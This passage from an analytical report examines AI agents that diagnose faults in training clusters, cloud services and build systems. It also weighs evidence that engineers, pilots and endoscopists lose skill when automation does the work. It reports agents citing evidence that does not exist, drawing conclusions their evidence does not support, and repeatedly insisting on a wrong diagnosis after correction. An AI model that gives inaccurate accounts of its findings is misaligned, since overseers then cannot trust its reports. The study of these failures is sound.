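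Two offline cases went well. One concerned a memory error that could come either from a mistake in a user's program, which is harmless to later jobs, or from failing hardware. Within an hour, after three rounds of correction, the agents had written a rule that told the two apart. In the other, a job on 2,048 accelerators failed with many ranks reporting NaNs at once. The agents narrowed the search to seven machines and then to one, and the team confirmed the answer by isolating that machine. Meta's engineers had needed several hours to several days for each fault of this kind. One success doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that agents could take over some cases that software has so far left to people.

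The Microsoft team also asked language models why some steps ran slowly, and the models suggested two causes the team hadn't known about. One was old data that earlier jobs had left in the machines' memory, and the other was Python's automatic memory clean-up, which ran at different moments on different ranks. Engineers decided what to do about both, and after their fixes, average throughput rose from 85 to 98 percent of its peak.

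AMD's agents have done more of the diagnosis themselves. In *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, Huang and Gu (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents runbooks (written diagnostic procedures) and access to logs, source code and a single database of measurements from the whole cluster. The agents cannot start or cancel jobs, so a mistaken agent can't damage a running job. The largest runs used 192 GPUs.

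In one training job, throughput fell by about a fifth, recovered, and fell again, with no error message. An engineer asked the AI agent why throughput was so bad. The agent matched each fall to a burst of resent network packets on particular machines and named four of them. The engineer resubmitted the job without those four, and throughput rose from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per GPU per second.

Another pair of runs had identical settings, but the run that started from a checkpoint was 1 percent slower. Nearly every measurement matched. The agent eventually found about 17 extra active threads on every machine and traced them to communication channels that the software opened while loading the checkpoint and never closed. Two patches cut the difference to 0.15 percent. A person might well have given up on a 1 percent difference, and agents seem best suited to long, dull comparisons like this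 one.

Huang and Gu chose five successful diagnoses to publish and reported no failures or success rate. They say that several of the five were hard to trace to a cause at first, and that the agent found the answer only after repeated analysis and correction. They list three limits: missing measurements, simultaneous faults, and high-impact actions, which a person should check independently. When a diagnosis fails, they amend the runbook.

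### Agents on cloud services and build systems

More data is available on online services, which fail differently from training runs. An online service handles many separate requests, so it can keep running after losing a machine, and engineers can often restore it by moving traffic elsewhere. A training job can't switch to spare machines without restarting.

In Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, Google's engineers sort their systems by how much they do without a person:

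| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | monitors | investigate, approve and carry out changes |
| L1, assisted | monitors and investigates | approve and carry out changes |
| L2, partial | monitors, investigates and carries out changes | approve each change |
| L3, high | all of this, for well-defined scenarios | handle new situations that need several steps |
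| L4, full | the whole incident, including a change of plan if the first fix fails | none of these steps |

Google's agent for responding to alerts, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. For critical operations, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval (L2), while for minor incidents it acts alone (L3). A separate program checks each action before it happens and can send an L3 action to a person if the risk looks unusually high. Engineers can also halt every agent at once. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of its investigation.

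Two of Google's tools have published effects on mean time to mitigate, the average time from the start of an incident to restored service. One shows the on-call engineer a likely cause and some steps to verify it. Google compared incidents with and without this tool in an A/B test and found that it reduced mean time to mitigate by 10 percent.

The other tool builds a dashboard for each incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 44 percent for "supported incidents" but don't say what they compared these with. Product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for the dashboards, so the supported incidents are probably the kinds that somebody had already anticipated. The 10 percent figure is safer to apply to other settings.

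Both numbers measure how quickly service was restored. They don't measure how often the suggested cause was right, because an engineer can restore service by moving traffic away from a fault without knowing what the fault is. Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents and scores it against verified human answers, but the paper doesn't publish the scores. Their absence matters more because the paper also describes artificially preserving manual skills as counterproductive.

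Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's build-and-test system, which compiles and checks code changes before release. One evening, a colleague of the on-call engineer reported that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The agent found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature flag (a setting that turns a piece of code on or off) that morning, and reported that it was safe to switch the flag back off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

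The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes. Anthropic, which sells the product, reports these times but no accuracy rate. It says that the agent isn't always right the first time and that engineers steer it as it works. The agent mostly proposes fixes as code changes, which the on-call engineer reviews.

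Build failures suit diagnosis by an agent because a recent change is often to blame, every change is recorded, and reversing one takes minutes and immediately shows whether the guess was right. On a training cluster, testing a guess can require restarting the whole job. If the fault takes five hours to appear, as the Samsung hang did, the test takes five hours too.

### Controlled tests of diagnosis

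The company reports omit the number of times an agent tried, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Researchers have reported this number for microservices, which are online applications made up of many small programs that call one another.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models on diagnosing 300 recorded faults from two test applications. For each fault, the models received the alerts it had set off and a map of how the application's parts connect. They either answered in one pass or investigated step by step with simple tools. Varying the models, methods and data produced 48,000 runs. A model could offer three ranked guesses, and a guess counted only if it named both the right component and the right type of fault.

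The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the right answer in its three guesses 36 percent of the time on the smaller application and 9 percent on the larger one. Random guessing would have scored 6 percent and 0.4 percent. Investigating step by step was often no better than answering in one pass, and for the smallest models it was much worse. Leaving out the records of calls between programs improved accuracy, because the models relied too heavily on those records and made too little use of other connections.

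These scores are a poor guide to current agents because Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own machines, and the stronger commercial models would probably do better. Newer models may still make the same kinds of mistakes, though. The researchers list 16 types, and several would be familiar to anyone who has debugged a cluster. A model identifies the component that reported a symptom as the cause, settles on one explanation too early, gets the order of events wrong, or cites evidence that isn't there.

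Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found related mistakes with newer models. They collected 5,000 investigations of 500 microservice faults, using nine agent designs with Qwen 3.5 and rerunning one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each fault, they traced by hand the path from the faulty service to the symptom, so they could check the agent's route as well as its answer. Accuracy fell as that path got longer. Agents reached wrong diagnoses by leaving out evidence, misreading it, or drawing conclusions it didn't support. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then went back to the symptom and blamed the affected service.

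An agent could also identify the right component but explain the failure incorrectly. Lu and colleagues cite another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76 percent of agents identified a correct service but only 61.5 percent followed a verified path to it. An engineer given the right component and the wrong mechanism may know enough to replace a machine, but not to fix a bug.

Some of these mistakes can be fixed. The researchers added two general checks to the agents, one that ties claims to evidence and one that verifies the conclusion. The share of faults with a correct first answer rose in every combination they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. They also found that the mix of mistakes depended more on the agent's design than on its model, so a better model alone may not remove the mistakes.

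Neither study includes a training cluster, so agents could do better or worse on clusters than the results suggest. Clusters are easier in one respect, because healthy machines in a training job do the same work at the same time and a faulty one tends to stand out. The Microsoft and Tencent systems both depend on this. Services in an online application do different jobs, so their measurements aren't expected to match. But long chains from fault to symptom, which lowered accuracy for Lu and colleagues, are common on clusters, where the GPU that reports a stall may be several hops from the one that caused it. An agent that misses a rank that never arrived is also making much the same mistake as one that blames the service that suffered from a fault instead of the service that caused it.

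### A lost cache that looked like a shortage of servers

The clearest account of an agent repeating the same mistake comes from Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the agent's model, Claude. He helps keep Claude available to its users, so his experience is with serving models, not training them. Palcuie says in his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that people often ask him whether Claude now handles the company's incidents, and that his answer is no. His answer is more credible because he has unlimited use of Claude and a strong commercial reason to say yes.

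When an alert arrives, he now often opens Claude first, before his dashboards. He divides incident response into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting, and he considers Claude superhuman at observing.

Palcuie's example is from New Year's Eve, when few staff were working and errors began to rise. Claude found the failing code, which handled images, and noticed that it had been live for weeks without trouble. It then looked at the failing requests and found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created from the same template. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug and not thought to call the team that handles account abuse.

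The trouble comes in working out what the observations mean, and his example is the lost cache. To answer a prompt, a model first processes the whole prompt and saves intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. It then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the saved results instead of reprocessing the prompt for each token. The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. If servers lose it, they have to reprocess a great many prompts with computing power that nobody had set aside for this.

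On Palcuie's graphs of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors begin, and requests and errors fall together at the end. Every time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that he should add servers. The load had increased, but the loss of the cache had caused it, and adding servers would not have fixed the cache.

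Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says an engineer can fix this particular case by adding a note to the file of standing instructions that Claude reads, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". An experienced engineer recognises the pattern from earlier outages, but he thinks a new colleague would accept the capacity explanation immediately. He worries about how new colleagues will get that experience if Claude handles the easier incidents.

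A mistake that came back after six corrections is hard to dismiss, but this is one engineer's account of one recurring kind of incident. He doesn't say how many other diagnoses Claude got right in the same period, or which version of the model made the mistake. The checks that Lu and colleagues added suggest that more careful use of evidence in general would help, in addition to notes about particular cases.

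The same mistake is easy to make on training clusters. A communication timeout looks like a network fault, but at Meta most of these timeouts began with the CPUs. Tencent's operators made this mistake when they saw a port down and scheduled a network repair. An agent that takes the most visible change as the cause would probably have reached the same conclusion.

### The cases that people will inherit

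If agents resolve some of the hard cases, the rest won't be a random sample. Judging by their successes, agents will resolve the cases with plenty of evidence and one faulty component, where the work is mostly searching. Examples are the four bad machines at AMD and the one that produced NaNs at Microsoft. Many of these cases take an engineer hours but don't require an unusual idea.

Faults that affect every machine in the same way will probably need human diagnosis for longer, because comparing ranks doesn't help if they are all wrong. The Microsoft team lists three such failures that made its training runs unstable. A numerical bug in a software library took four days to diagnose, a badly chosen pair of training settings took 11, and a poor choice of starting values for part of the model took 14. In each case, it was hard to tell at first whether the hardware, the software or the model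 design was at fault. OpenAI's faulty summation function in the GPT-4.5 run seems to have been a similar problem. AMD's agent did solve one fault that was identical on every machine, the extra threads, but it had a healthy run with the same settings for comparison. A laboratory training its largest model yet often has no such run.

People will also have to handle cases where evidence is missing or several faults overlap, since Huang and Gu say their agents struggle with both. New hardware and larger clusters produce many such cases, because monitoring usually improves after a failure has shown what was missing.

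An agent's misdiagnosis is harder to notice than a failure of restart software, which leaves the job visibly down, because a wrong explanation may sound as good as a right one. Suppose that a cluster has ten hard cases, and that agents diagnose eight, six of them correctly. People inherit four cases, two with no diagnosis and two with a false one. Nothing marks the false ones, so somebody has to check all eight diagnoses. Checking is easy if isolating a machine settles the matter, as it did at Microsoft, but much harder if the diagnosis concerns a rare bug, or if adding servers makes the graphs look better for a while. Engineers may also accept a wrong diagnosis for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as time pressure.

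Agents have less to guide them in novel incidents, because much of what they know about diagnosis came from people who had done it by hand. AMD's runbooks record the methods of senior engineers. Google guides AI Operator with examples of how its experts investigated past incidents. For one class of bug, Anthropic's agent for build failures follows a 617-line procedure that an engineer developed by working through a real incident with Claude step by step. Microsoft's rule-writing agents need less of this help, but they still start from a failure that has already happened. When no one has seen a failure before, there is no runbook for it, and an agent falls back on its general habits of reasoning, including the one that led to repeated recommendations to add servers. The engineer on call then has to notice that the agent's explanation doesn't fit, which Palcuie could do because he had seen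 the same outage many times before.

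## Whether experienced engineers lose diagnostic skill

Palcuie could reject Claude's account of the lost cache because he had worked through the same kind of outage many times. If agents took over most of those incidents and he went two years without diagnosing one, Bainbridge would have expected him to get worse at it, though she had no measurements to show it. Psychologists, aviation researchers and doctors have since gathered evidence on how well people keep skills they seldom use. Very little of it concerns software, so any conclusion about skill loss on training clusters depends mostly on how well findings from other jobs apply.

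### How fast an unused skill fades

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much skill people lose when they stop doing a task they have learned. Skill had barely declined right after training (0.01 standard deviations), but after more than a year without use it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap performs about as well as someone at the 8th percentile did when training ended.

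People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, than on physical ones, and more on tasks judged by accuracy than on tasks judged by speed. Diagnosing a hung training job is a cognitive task, and the engineer has to get the answer right. But people retained more skill on natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments, than on artificial ones, such as mazes, and real work is natural in this sense.

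Earlier studies had also found that people retain problem solving better than fixed sequences of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. Arthur and colleagues expected the same, but their summary of results doesn't list it among the differences they confirmed. If the pattern holds, an engineer would forget the exact commands for taking a faulty machine out of service before forgetting how to diagnose one, and the commands are easy to look up.

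This research tends to overstate how quickly people lose skills in working life. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results, and participants did not use the skill between training and test. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally, because they counted that as practice. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that mental rehearsal helps people retain cognitive skills more than physical ones. The rapid loss of cognitive skills was therefore found in people who neither did the task nor rehearsed it mentally. An engineer who reads an agent's diagnosis and follows its reasoning is at least thinking about hangs, though probably less hard than someone who has to find the answer.

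*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people's accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations with each month of non-use. They lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The analysis covers only procedures with a physical component, and Arthur and colleagues' evidence suggests that skill in these should last longer than skill in pure reasoning.

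Taken at face value, these numbers would be alarming for a training cluster. If the gain from training kept halving every 6.5 months and each hard case fully restored it, an engineer would have a little under half of it left after the Llama 3 gap of 216 days. If agents took two-thirds of the cases, the gap would grow to 648 days and about a tenth would be left.

That calculation is too pessimistic for experienced people because it treats them as if they had just finished a course. Arthur and colleagues write that the biggest single influence on retention appears to be overlearning, which means practising well past the point of first getting something right. MITRE's 2021 review of research on skill retention describes a tracking-task experiment in which rehearsal before the retest helped people who had trained for five days but made no difference for those who had trained for ten.

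How far overlearning protects a cluster engineer's diagnostic skill depends on what they have practised. An engineer who gets a hard case, such as a hang across thousands of GPUs, every 108 to 216 days will have handled between five and ten in three years on call. The same engineer may have debugged thousands of ordinary program failures. Their general debugging habits are thoroughly overlearned, but they may have seen too few large hangs to overlearn how to diagnose them.

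The shape of the decay curve is also less certain than a halving suggests. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. For gaps longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and did not rise steadily with the length of the gap.

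### Pilots who rely on automation

Airline pilots are a better comparison than laboratory volunteers because they are fully trained and work for years with automation doing most of their routine flying. Casner and colleagues (2014) used simulator tests to study which of their skills last. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise the finding that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight also requires. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, identify the cognitive skills that suffered as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

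The pilots' pattern fits the split Arthur and colleagues found between cognitive and physical tasks. It is also bad for engineers, who hardly use the skills that held up. If the pattern carried over unchanged, an on-call engineer would still type quickly but be worse at working out what was wrong.

But a pilot diagnosing a failure by hand must also fly the aircraft, so a poor result can come from having too much to attend to as well as from faded skill. An engineer with a stalled job has only the diagnosis to do.

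Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach without the autopilot, following instruments down towards the runway. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying.

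A long career did not make up for a lack of recent practice, so overlearning offers less reassurance. The finding is compatible with Casner's, because manual skills can decline without practice and still hold up better than cognitive ones. The researchers chose pilots at random, which makes the sample typical of the pilots available, but they did not assign them different amounts of practice. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often and also be better at it, so the difference in skill may not come from practice alone.

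Gan and Gan say that none of the evidence from aviation or medicine isolates the mechanism. To do that, researchers would have to show that changing how much people practise affects how well they later perform without help.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist uses a camera to search the patient's colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

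Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

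The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Ordinary skill decay, meaning loss through lack of use, is an unlikely explanation, because these doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 percent) without AI after the software arrived. Three months of using AI for about half their examinations should not undo decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker could lose that habit fairly quickly.

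Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were also younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it.

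In the later period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of AI-assisted examinations, compared with 28.4 percent of unaided examinations in the earlier period. Trials have generally shown that the software raises detection, so these figures are hard to reconcile with a loss confined to unaided work. Something may have lowered detection in both kinds of examination. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suspecting that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because exposure to it has already reduced the skill of the doctors in the comparison group.

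The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which could be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to come back down by themselves.

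Margondai and colleagues report another objection, from letters to the journal, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas found per examination dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study was too small to show whether that was chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

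van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as making sure the camera has seen the whole colon wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

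Two other studies did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. From the first phase to the last, the rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three.

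The Norwegian study had so few doctors that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The two results are also not quite comparable, because the Polish study measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. They suggest that the loss may be temporary. The studies don't come from rival groups, since Yuichi Mori worked on both.

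The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who never relied on the software would have performed about as well after it was removed.

The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), lasted three years at a single centre with the software in half of its examination rooms. It included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The doctors presumably worked in both kinds of room, as in the Polish study, so a temporary loss during exposure doesn't explain why the results differ.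 However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are, which seems right. The Polish study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but we can't reliably use it to predict how much skill other people will lose.

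### What software engineers report

The evidence for software engineers is thinner still. Margondai and colleagues describe it as limited to self-report and industry telemetry (statistics collected from tools and code), with no causal evidence yet. They also cite a survey in which 319 knowledge workers in many kinds of jobs described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported.

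*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on accounts from experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The paper describes them treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, and assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Some had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

These accounts describe what people do while an agent is available, not what they could do without one. A developer who has stopped reading code closely may still be able to. The accounts can also miss a real loss of skill, because people who no longer diagnose failures get no signal that they have become worse at it and may honestly report that nothing has changed.

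Workplace performance figures don't show whether engineers are losing skill. Gan and Gan note that a measurement taken while the tool is helping can't distinguish a person who is learning from one who is losing skill. Google's 10 percent reduction in mean time to mitigate, for example, could have occurred whether its engineers' own skill had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

### From cockpits and clinics to clusters

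Diagnosing cluster faults is mostly reasoning, and reasoning skills were among those that faded fastest in laboratory studies and among pilots. Several features of the job should slow this loss, though some protect less than they appear to.

During a failure, engineers can consult source code, logs, runbooks and write-ups of past incidents, and nobody expects them to remember these. Arthur and colleagues found less loss on tests of recognition than on tests of recall, and an engineer searching documentation mostly needs to recognise the relevant part.

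This protects facts and commands very well, but judgement about what to suspect less well. Palcuie suspected the cache without looking up the link between a lost cache and a doubling of requests. Somebody who doesn't suspect the cache has no reason to open the page about caches, and no page covers a novel incident.

Engineers also have time to warm up. *Procedural skill retention and decay* cautions researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test, because relearning makes retention look better than it is. But relearning helps an on-call engineer, since a job that has already stopped won't get any worse while they spend an hour getting used to reading flight-recorder logs again. An experienced engineer who is out of practice is therefore more likely to start slowly than to fail completely, and how much the delay matters depends on what an idle cluster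 costs.

The best reason to expect little decay is that many engineers practise related skills every day. Someone who writes the training framework reads call stacks, traces mismatched data shapes and works out why a small test job won't start. The research on skill decay mostly measured people who had stopped practising entirely, which these engineers haven't. Bainbridge's plant operators had no comparable practice, because their ordinary work didn't include working out why a process had gone wrong.

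That protection covers engineers who build the systems and also take turns on call. It is much weaker for a dedicated operations team, whose members got most of their practice from responding to failures and would be left approving an agent's work. It also depends on engineers doing the building themselves. If coding agents also write the framework and debug the small test jobs, engineers lose both the related practice and the direct practice. The accounts of developers who feel distant from their own code suggest that this has started for some of them.

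The colonoscopy findings apply to only part of the work of operating a cluster. An endoscopist has to notice things unprompted throughout the examination. On a cluster, watchdog timers and health checks already do most of the noticing, and a hang eventually becomes obvious. But alarms can miss slowdowns. The Tencent engineer was browsing a dashboard when they found a slow rank that no alarm had caught. Engineers who come to expect an agent to flag such things may stop browsing. As in Poland, that habit could change within months, even if the engineers still know how to read the dashboard.

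An engineer's knowledge of how a cluster fails goes out of date, whereas an endoscopist's knowledge of what an adenoma looks like stays true for a whole career. After the library update that turned Reflection's network-card hangs into crashes, an engineer who remembered the old behaviour perfectly would look for the wrong symptom. Arthur and colleagues found that people retain a skill better when test conditions resemble those in which they learned it, and each year new chips and software make a cluster less like the one its engineers learned on.

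An experienced engineer's knowledge can go out of date as the cluster changes, though this isn't strictly skill decay because the engineer hasn't lost anything. Engineers learn how the current system behaves partly from routine failures, and they lose that source when restart software and agents handle the failures first. Engineers who build the new system will pick up some of the changes anyway. An engineer who spent several years diagnosing hangs by hand and then two years approving an agent's diagnoses would still know a great deal, but some of it would be about machines the laboratory no longer runs.

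## Whether new engineers learn to diagnose

An engineer who joins a laboratory after the agents arrive starts with no skill at diagnosing its cluster. Bainbridge worried about plant operators in the same position, who would lack the manual experience that the first automated plants relied on. Her comment on computers that advise people fits AI agents better than most of her paper does. She wrote that an operator who follows the computer's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

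Bainbridge could only predict how automation would affect the next generation of operators. Researchers have since run experiments in which people learn something with AI help and then take a test without it. None of these experiments involves on-call engineers, who learn their job in an unusual way.

### Postmortems, shadowing and easy incidents

*Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes how to train newcomers. The plan is for them to start with postmortems (written reviews of past incidents) and try to work out for themselves how the systems fit together. They shadow the on-call engineer early and compare notes, take on substantial projects, and become the main responder only once they understand the service as a whole.

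Training is often rough. Palcuie spent his first three months at Anthropic on call alone for the system that serves Claude, which he describes as a fast, effective and really stressful way to learn. He then trained everyone else. He also used to make junior engineers who had played a small part in an incident write the two- or three-page postmortem. He knows they found it a chore, but he wanted them to learn how the system's parts could fail together.

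Easy incidents give newcomers their first chance to act. An engineer who rolls back a bad release learns where the command is, which graphs should move and how long recovery takes, and finds out within minutes whether the diagnosis was right. On training clusters, newcomers had lost many of these chances before agents existed, because restart software recovers the job before anyone looks at it.

Agents now do several of the other steps too. The engineer who set up the agent on Anthropic's build-and-test system reports that Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. Claude also writes the postmortems and the weekly handover. After each incident, it adds the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering to a file of lessons, which it reads before the next investigation. When the engineer drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the measurements,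 Claude added a rule to query the data first.

A file like this preserves what the team has found out for newcomers to read, but writing a postmortem also used to teach the writer something. Palcuie's team also has Claude draft postmortems, and he insists that people review them because the drafts tend to settle on a single cause and miss the system's history. Claude marks the passages it is unsure of, and the document isn't official until somebody has resolved them. A junior engineer could learn a lot by finding the answers, but a busy team will probably ask the senior engineer who already knows them.

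### Palcuie's learning problem

Near the end of his talk, Palcuie raises what he calls the learning problem, which he says he hasn't resolved. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works.

He worries that approving a correct fix provides little of the experience that makes senior responders good, which comes from being burnt by past incidents and watching other people debug. He also worries that junior engineers miss the easier incidents and never have to enter a rollback command under pressure, so they may misjudge how to respond to a major incident that the model can't fix.

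The third part concerns motivation. Palcuie says critical services have small on-call teams, rather than a rota of 50 or 100 senior engineers who each serve once a year, because people who expect another alert next week will spend the time in between fixing its cause. If an agent handles the alerts, the team has less reason to prevent them.

This third part seems the weakest. Palcuie himself passes on some early career advice that engineers don't get promoted for fixing incidents, and says that making a whole class of incident impossible is what counts at senior levels. That reward remains when the alerts stop. *On-Call*, a chapter of Google's workbook, also sets aside at least half of reliability engineers' time for projects, which gives them time for prevention. The engineer behind Anthropic's build agent says it has freed him to work on longer-term changes to the system. Stalled training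 runs are expensive whether or not they wake anyone, so managers also have a reason to want fewer of them.

Palcuie also tells a story that suggests the opposite. He was reading logs by hand to find out why programs in production were crashing. A teammate who had joined two or three months earlier, and had not yet trained for on-call duty, had Claude read the same logs. Before Palcuie had finished the two pages he was reading, the newcomer had the file, the line number and the failed check, which concerned a duplicate identifier. The newcomer then asked for the number of crashes over time, and Claude also reported that they were happening on two independent hardware platforms, so there was no need to ask the cloud providers about them. Palcuie thinks his teammate was more effective than experienced colleagues because the newcomer had no habit of looking manually.

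The story shows that a newcomer can contribute to an incident much earlier than before, but not that he learned to diagnose one. Palcuie notes that Claude was only gathering signals at this stage, and the location of a crash doesn't explain why two things had the same identifier. Since Palcuie expects a new colleague to believe Claude about the lost cache, the same person could be faster than an expert on one incident and confidently wrong on the next, without being able to tell the difference.

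### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a situation close to the junior engineer's. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, as though following a tutorial for a new tool at work. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and would write the complete answer on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

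The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or 15 to 17 percentage points depending on which published figures one uses. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked by hand did better than about 77 percent of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result goes against his employer's commercial interest.

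The gap between participants with and without AI was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but their explanation is plausible. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the task, and the median participant with AI ran into one. People had to learn how the library worked to fix some of these errors. For example, one warning said that the program had created a task and never waited for it to run, and people whose code worked the first time didn't see it.

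More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This matters for clusters because many of the people laboratories hire to run them are strong programmers who have never had to work out why a collective operation hung.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

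| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
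| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. Those who had the assistant do their debugging scored worst and were also the slowest. Their use of the assistant is the closest to how an on-call engineer uses a diagnostic agent. But there were only four of them, and they may have relied on the assistant because they were already struggling. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the analysis doesn't establish that these habits caused the scores.

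The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward. They used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm because they require less user involvement.

### Repeating the test with agents and planted faults

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built better websites but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better overall, and worse than chatbot users whose first version had been equally good.

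The loss was clear on three of the four types of question, but not on those that asked how the website would behave if part of its code changed. That exception matters because predicting the effect of a change is closer to diagnosis than remembering which functions a file contains.

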